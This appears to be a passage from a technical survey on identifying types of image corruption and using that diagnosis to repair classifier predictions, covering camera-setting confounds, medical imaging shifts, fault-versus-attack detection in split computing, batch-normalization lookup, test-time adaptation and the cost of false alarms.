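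Damage in ordinary photographs may also affect only part of the picture. *Visual Distortion Detection in UGC Images Using Large Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a test in which models had to find the damaged areas in users' photographs and identify which of eight types of damage each area had. It concludes that general models, which write out the coordinates as text, may not be accurate enough for this. VIGIL-8B, a model trained for the task, did better than conventional object detectors. These tests all used images, so they provide little evidence of how well a model would name audio effects.

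### One symptom, several causes

Even when the type of corruption is identified correctly, several faults could have caused it. Suppose that, on a particular device, an unfocused lens accounts for 60% of blurred images, a moving camera for 30%, and software that smooths away too much detail for 10%. If all three produce the same kind of blur, a technician who knows only that the image is blurred has only those odds to go on. Narrowing down the cause requires other information, such as whether the blur appeared suddenly or stops when the camera is still.

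Causes of corruption can overlap closely in photographs from real cameras. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 photographs from Tiny ImageNet on a screen in a dark room. They photographed the screen with different camera settings, with the ceiling lamps on and off, to create ImageNet-ES, a set of 202,000 images.

They varied three settings. ISO controls the sensor's sensitivity to light, shutter speed controls how long light reaches the sensor, and aperture is the size of the lens opening. Each can make a picture too bright. For example, opening the aperture from f/20 to f/5 lets in 16 times as much light, and raising the ISO from 200 to 3,200 has the same effect on brightness. An engineer who knew only that an image was too bright couldn't tell which setting was wrong.

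A second symptom can help identify the cause. High ISO adds noise, a slow shutter blurs anything that moves, and a wide aperture keeps only part of the scene in focus. Noise in an image that is too bright suggests that the ISO is too high. But the pictures in ImageNet-ES were still and flat, so a slow shutter or a wide aperture would probably have left few such clues. Because the camera settings for each image are known, the dataset could be a demanding test for a classifier that names causes.

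In a dark room, a camera with automatic exposure may raise its ISO, which makes the picture noisy. A classifier that labels the corruption as noise is right, but the sensor is working normally and the best remedy is to switch on a lamp.

Baek and colleagues also found that common detectors scored these images inconsistently, with scores ranging from those of typical clean images to those of completely unfamiliar ones. The digital alterations that developers often use in training did not cover the changes in the real photographs. Adding real variations to the training images made a model more robust, even on ImageNet-C. High accuracy on software-made corruptions may therefore not carry over to images from a real camera.

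Medical imaging has a similar problem, because a change in the images may come from the equipment or from the patients. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) separates these causes by introducing a variable Z for the patient's actual anatomy, which nobody observes directly. If X is the image, then

P(X) = Σ P(X | Z) P(Z),

where the sum runs over all possible anatomies. A new scanner changes P(X | Z), the images that a given anatomy produces. A different mix of patients changes P(Z). A hospital sees only the images, so it can measure changes in P(X) but can't always tell which of the two terms changed. If mammograms become darker, for instance, the scanner may have new settings, or more of the patients may have less dense breast tissue. Scanning the same test object before and after the change would separate these explanations, because the object's anatomy, so to speak, stays the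 same.

This is why the method of Roschewitz and colleagues can't distinguish a new scanner from new patients. They suggest also monitoring patient details such as age and sex, but this reveals only changes in details the hospital records.

However, their method can recognise a mixture of a change in the images and a change in how common a disease is. With 1,000 images, it correctly identified such mixtures 85% of the time, although the results varied between collections. It identified all the mixtures involving different sources of eye images, but only 77% of those involving different chest X-ray scanners.

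Distinguishing these changes matters because the remedies differ. If a disease becomes more common, adjusting the model's output probabilities may be enough. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the same adjustment can make a model much worse if the real cause is a new scanner.

### Telling a hardware fault from an attack

Identifying a corruption sometimes means determining whether someone caused it on purpose. Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, studied systems in which a small device runs the first layers of a network and sends the intermediate features to a server, which runs the rest. These features can be wrong because the device's hardware miscalculated, or because an attacker made tiny changes to the image that lead the network to a wrong answer.

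Hardware faults and attacks differ somewhat from the corruptions discussed so far. A hardware fault damages the features instead of the image, and an attack may leave the image looking unchanged. A hardware fault calls for a self-test or maintenance, while an attack is a reason to distrust the source of the images.

Esposito and colleagues simulated both on a standard image network, ResNet-50. For faults, they flipped bits in blocks of the network's calculations, in patterns based on how hardware errors spread. For attacks, they changed each image in small steps, up to 300 times, until the network's answer changed. They then trained a small classifier on the server to sort features into clean, faulty and attacked. These are its results when the device compressed its features to three channels:

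| True source | Called clean | Called faulty | Called attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.58% | 0% | 4.42% |
| Hardware fault | 1.27% | 96.69% | 2.04% |
| Attack | 2.01% | 0.03% | 97.96% |

With equal numbers of cases from each source, the classifier gets 3.3% wrong. Merging "faulty" and "attacked" into a single answer lowers this only to 2.6%, so identifying the source is only slightly harder than detecting a problem.

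With only one channel, the classifier never confused a fault with an attack, but it labelled 16% of clean features as attacked and 13% of attacked features as clean. The difficult part was detecting attacks, which resemble clean inputs much more than faults do. In the three-channel version, the features had a standard deviation of 0.70 for clean inputs, 0.74 for attacks and 0.11 for faults.

False alarms could still be a problem in practice. Among 10,000 clean inputs, the three-channel version would wrongly flag about 440 as attacks, which could far outnumber the real ones. The classifier also adds about 31% to the number of operations.

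Esposito and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on the same kinds of faults and attacks. An attacker who knew about the classifier might design changes that it would label as clean or as a hardware fault. It has no label for ordinary damage to the image, so it would have to label a photograph taken through a dirty lens as clean, faulty or attacked.

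## Does knowing the type help to repair the predictions?

Knowing the type of corruption can help to repair a base model's predictions, even when the diagnosis is often slightly wrong. But other methods recover much of the lost accuracy without identifying the type. Also, where corrupted inputs are rare, the harm from false alarms can outweigh the benefit of the repairs.

### Looking up a repair

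Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale the network's internal signals. For a signal with value a, the layer computes (a − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation over the training images, then applies a learned scale and shift. The stored means and variances are called the network's normalization statistics.

Corruption can make these statistics wrong. Suppose a signal has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, so the layer turns a value of 3 into (3 − 2)/1 = 1. Noise raises the mean to 5 and the standard deviation to 2, and the same part of the picture produces a 7. With the clean statistics, the layer turns this into 5, far outside the range that later layers normally receive. With statistics from noisy images, it gets (7 − 5)/2 = 1, the same as for the clean image.

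Rezaei and Norouzzadeh built their repair on this idea. They store one set of statistics for each of 15 corruption types, identify the type from the image's Fourier spectrum, and swap in the matching set before the base model classifies the image. The model's weights stay the same, and computing the statistics requires only corrupted images, not object labels.

On average over five networks, accuracy on corrupted images rose by about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C and 4 on ImageNet-C. The gains were largest for noise. With the small network ResNet-20, for example, accuracy rose from 43% to 62% on Gaussian noise but hardly changed on brightness and JPEG compression. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, because the corruption classifier sometimes labels a clean image as corrupted and the model then uses the wrong statistics.

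That small loss matters if most inputs are clean. If a share p of the inputs is corrupted, the average change in accuracy is p × (gain on corrupted images) − (1 − p) × (loss on clean images). Setting this to zero gives the share above which the repair is worthwhile:

| Benchmark and network | Change on corrupted images | Change on clean images | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-20 | +7.9 points | −0.8 points | 9% |
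| CIFAR-10-C, WRN-28-10 | +7.7 points | −0.2 points | 2% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | +4.3 points | −1.1 points | 20% |
| ImageNet-C, Wide ResNet-50 | +3.2 points | −1.4 points | 31% |

If only 2% of inputs were corrupted, using the lookup on every image would lower ResNet-20's overall accuracy by about 0.6 points. A detector that starts the lookup only when something seems wrong would avoid most of this loss.

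### Why a classifier that is right half the time can be enough

The classifier used to achieve these gains identifies the corruption type correctly for only about half of the images in CIFAR-10-C, but it mostly confuses types that need similar statistics. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh found that using statistics from a dissimilar type often made accuracy much worse.

Let G(i, j) be the change in accuracy when the model processes images of type i with the statistics for type j. The average change for type i is then

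Σⱼ P(classifier answers j when the type is i) × G(i, j).

Suppose using the statistics for the correct corruption type adds 12 points, using those for a similar type adds 10, and using those for a dissimilar type subtracts 5. If the classifier picks the correct type 50% of the time, a similar type 35% of the time and a dissimilar type 15% of the time, the average gain is 6 + 3.5 − 0.75 = 8.75 points, or 73% of the gain from a perfect classifier. If every wrong pick were a dissimilar type, the average gain would be only 3.5 points. In the smart-glasses study, Corti and colleagues similarly recovered most of the available gain with an unreliable classifier.

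Knowing the exact corruption type doesn't guarantee a good repair. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested recomputing batch normalization statistics from 32 images with the same corruption type and severity as the test images. At severity 3, this raised ResNet-20's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 33% to 62%. Training the network on that noise gave 88%, so the new statistics closed only about half of the gap. On brightened images, using statistics from images with the same corruption lowered accuracy from 90% to 83%.

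Rezaei and Norouzzadeh averaged each corruption type's statistics with the clean ones, which may explain why their repair barely changed accuracy on brightened images. Averaging limits the harm from bad statistics but probably also limits the benefit of good ones.

### Statistics that adapt during use

A system can also keep recomputing its statistics from recent inputs without identifying the type of corruption. This works if the corruption lasts long enough. Rezaei and Norouzzadeh tested the method with statistics from the last ten batches of 16 images, so after the type changed, it took 160 new images to replace all the old ones.

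Lookup did better than continuous adaptation at almost every rate of change. Continuous adaptation did better only when each corruption lasted for 32 batches, or 512 images, and then only for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and for VGG-19 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. A car's camera recording 30 frames a second takes 512 frames in 17 seconds, so a drive through fog would easily last long enough, but a hospital program that receives scans from several machines in random order might never get that many images in a row with the same corruption.

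Camuffo, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Model Robustness to Input Corruptions by Per-corruption Adaptation of Normalization Statistics*, combined diagnosis with continuous adaptation. Their system, PAN, works as follows:

1. Train a network to turn images into features, using a contrastive loss that pulls images of the same corruption type towards a shared point and pushes them away from the points of other types.
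2. Average the features of each type to get one prototype per type.
3. Assign each new image to the type with the nearest prototype.
4. Keep a separate set of normalization statistics for each type, starting from the clean ones, and update only the set for the assigned type.

A system that identifies the corruption type can keep a separate set of statistics for each type, so foggy and noisy images can alternate without mixing their statistics. If the system always mistook shot noise for Gaussian noise, the two would share a set, which should do little harm because similar statistics work for both.

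With ResNet-18, PAN raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 57.7% to 80.9%, and on CIFAR-100-C from 33.4% to 62.1%. These gains are much larger than those from lookup, but the unadapted network was also much less accurate than the ones in Rezaei and Norouzzadeh's test, so it had more room to improve.

A closer comparison is possible on ImageNet-C, where all three studies tested ResNet-18:

| Method | Before | After | Gain |
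|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted type, stored statistics | 31.7% | 35.9% | 4.2 points |
| PAN: predicted type, updated statistics | 31.7% | 39.0% | 7.3 points |
| True type and severity, statistics from 32 images | 32.9% | 41.8% | 8.9 points |

PAN recovered most of the gain that Benz and colleagues got from knowing the true type and severity of the corruption. Wrong diagnoses don't fully explain the smaller gain from stored statistics, since that method also used one set of statistics for all severities and averaged it with the clean statistics.

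Diagnosing the corruption added 0.06 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card, where PAN otherwise took 1.54 milliseconds. The statistics can also be small, because Camuffo and colleagues got 99.2% of the gain by adapting only the first normalization layer. A layer with 64 signals needs 128 numbers per corruption type, or 512 bytes at four bytes each.

PAN's gains were smaller on real photographs. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 43.8% on VizWiz, a collection of pictures taken by blind people, and from 42.5% to 43.8% on OpenLORIS, which shows household and office objects under varying conditions. On driving scenes in fog, rain, snow or darkness, a score for labelling every pixel rose from 37.8 to 40.1. Camuffo and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to corruption types that occur together, since an image that is both dark and blurred doesn't match either set of statistics well.

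The VizWiz result suggests that only part of PAN's gain came from identifying the type of corruption. Accuracy rose by 6.1 points on corrupted photographs but also by 5.1 points on clean ones, so PAN may have adapted to the general look of the collection as well as to its defects.

### Specialist branches and denoisers

A diagnosis can also select a different part of the base model. Pacheco, Oliveira and Couto, in *Early-exit deep neural networks for distorted images*, trained separate output branches for clean, blurred and noisy images, attached to shared layers. A classifier chooses which branches to use, defaulting to the clean ones if it finds no distortion. The blur branches did best on blurred images but poorly on noisy ones, and the noise branches did the reverse, so mistaking blur for noise would lower accuracy. The accuracy tests ran each set of branches without the classifier, so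 they don't include the effect of wrong diagnoses.

Another approach is to clean the image before the base model receives it. *CorrGAN* (Haque, Budnik and Yang, 2022) trains a separate denoising network for each type of corruption. Denoising corrected up to 75.2% of the base model's errors. The classifier that selects the denoiser was 97.47% accurate, but it only had to distinguish fog from changed brightness. The test also left out images that the base model had classified correctly, so it doesn't measure how many of those the model would misclassify after denoising.

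### Repair without naming the type

Methods that don't identify the type of corruption can also produce large gains, which is the strongest reason to doubt that repair needs a diagnosis. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) tested three such methods on the 15 main corruption types of CIFAR-10-C at all five severities. The simplest recomputes the normalization statistics from the current batch of 200 images. It raised the average accuracy of a WRN-28-10 network from 73.5% to 85.6%. TENT, which also adjusts the learned scales and shifts to make the predictions more confident, gained about one percentage point more.

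Rezaei and Norouzzadeh tested the same network design, but their trained network started at 76.8%, so it was a different network and the gains are not directly comparable.

Recomputing the statistics added 26 points of accuracy on noise but less than 5 on weather corruptions. Each method also lowered accuracy in 6 or 7 of the 75 combinations of type and severity, mainly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus. For example, TENT lost 1.1 points on the mildest brightness change. The unadapted model was already at least 90% accurate in these cases. A diagnosis could help by identifying cases where the model is better left unadapted, although mild corruptions are also the hardest to detect.

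These methods didn't need to identify the type of corruption, but they were tested on batches that each contained a single type at a single severity. Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran a stream in which the type changed every 32 batches and found no lasting decline, but they didn't test faster switching. A batch that mixes fog with noise would produce statistics that fit neither type.

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 rose from 57.7% to 79.9% with a method that doesn't identify the corruption type. The method uses batch statistics and averages the model's outputs for each image and its mirror image. PAN also started from 57.7%, but the networks may differ, so the one-point difference between the final accuracies doesn't measure the value of identifying the type.

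Camuffo and colleagues compared PAN with methods that don't name the type, but most of their CIFAR figures for those methods come from a study of streams in which neighbouring images are related. On those streams, recomputing the statistics gives only 26.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, less than half that of the unadapted model. This is probably because the statistics of a batch of mostly dogs reflect dogs as well as the corruption. We don't know whether PAN was tested on the same streams, so we can't conclude that naming the type caused its advantage.

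Drift-TTA avoids batch statistics. Sabour and colleagues added small trainable matrices, called adapters, to a frozen network and trained them to move the internal features of a corrupted image towards those of its clean version, at every layer from the first adapted one onwards. After training, the adapters can process a single image and don't need its corruption type. They also work on vision transformers, which normally have no batch normalization layers and so can't use the lookup described above.

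For each of the 15 main corruption types, Sabour and colleagues trained adapters on the other 14 and tested them on the one left out. Together with a step that adjusts their strength to each batch, the adapters raised average accuracy on CIFAR-100-C at severity 5 from 61.6% to 78.2%. A version trained without clean images averaged 74.9%, but it reduced accuracy on impulse noise from 54.1% to 45.3%. The method never has to name the corruption type, but it can therefore still reduce accuracy on a type left out of training.

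That test used a different set of adapters for each missing type. In a more realistic one, a single set trained on all 15 main types had to handle the four extra types, with no adjustment during use:

| Average accuracy on the four extra types | Unadapted | With adapters |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 80.3% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.9% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 62.9% | 67.4% |

On CIFAR-10-C, nearly all of the improvement came from speckle noise and Gaussian blur, which closely resemble corruption types in the training set. Accuracy on spatter and saturation was already about 94% and rose by less than one percentage point.

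*Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) takes a similar approach for vehicles that combine cameras with laser scanners. It trains its image repair module on 12 families of corruption, sometimes two at once, and the module doesn't need to be given the type or severity when it is used. Such methods may be enough if the only aim is to restore accuracy, but a technician couldn't use them to find out that the lens needs cleaning.

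### When most alarms are false

When corrupted inputs are rare, false alarms limit how often the whole system gives a correct diagnosis. Suppose 2% of 10,000 inputs are corrupted. A detector flags 90% of the corrupted inputs and 5% of the clean ones. A classifier that cannot label an input clean then identifies the type correctly for 68% of the corrupted inputs it receives.

| | Number of inputs |
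|---|---|
| Corrupted inputs flagged (90% of 200) | 180 |
| Clean inputs flagged (5% of 9,800) | 490 |
| Total alarms | 670 |
| Corrupted inputs with the right diagnosis (68% of 180) | 122 |

Only 27% of the alarms are real, and 18% lead to the right diagnosis. In the other 82%, the system either reports a corruption that isn't there or names the wrong type. A better classifier could raise the share of right diagnoses to 27% at most, because any type it names for a false alarm is wrong.

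The share of alarms with the right diagnosis depends heavily on how common corruption is. With the same detector and classifier, it rises to 45% if 10% of inputs are corrupted, and to 64% if half are, as in many benchmark tests.

The assumed detector is also better than many real ones on single images. On VGG16, the MACS detector of Capelli and colleagues flagged 46% of the most strongly corrupted images and 12% of clean ones. At those rates, if 2% of images were corrupted, only about 5% of alarms would lead to the right diagnosis.

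Adding a "clean" label lets the classifier dismiss false alarms. Suppose it correctly labels 80% of them as clean, leaving 98. Among the 180 corrupted inputs, it wrongly labels 5% as clean and identifies the right type for 65%, slightly fewer than before because there is one more possible label. It now labels 269 inputs as corrupted and identifies the right type for 117 of them, or 43%. The 80% may be optimistic, though, since the clean images that set off the detector are probably the ones that look most corrupted.

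An alarm based on a window of inputs can help more if the corruption lasts. Suppose the 200 corrupted inputs come in two unbroken runs, each filling a window of 100. A clean window produces about 5 flags on average and a corrupted one about 90. If the alarm requires 20 flags and the detector's errors are independent, a clean window has less than a one-in-a-million chance of raising it. Almost every alarm is then real, and the classifier identifies the right type for about 68% of the inputs in those windows.

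Ghanathe and Wilton start their classifier, DEBUG-HD, after a windowed alarm, so the 18% is not an estimate of how it would perform. But if the 200 corrupted inputs were scattered evenly, each window would contain only two and produce about 7 flags, too few to raise an alarm.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

Plain accuracy counts every wrong diagnosis equally. But confusing two types of noise may not change the repair, while mistaking fog for dirt on the lens does, because wiping the lens won't clear the fog.

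To account for this, a system can choose the action with the lowest expected cost,

Σ P(type c, given the image) × cost(action, c),

where the sum runs over the possible types. Suppose a car's classifier gives dirt a probability of 80% and fog 20%. Slowing down costs 10 units of lost time if the problem is only dirt, while wiping the lens and driving on at full speed costs 100 if the problem is fog. Treat the correct actions as free. Wiping then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and slowing down costs 0.8 × 10 = 8. The car should slow down, even though dirt is four times as likely.

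The same calculation can favor the less accurate of two classifiers. Suppose one is 85% accurate and confuses only noises that need the same filter, with a loss of 1 unit per error. The other is 95% accurate, but all its errors confuse fog with dirt, with an average loss of 50 units. The average loss per diagnosis is 0.15 units for the first classifier and 2.5 for the second.
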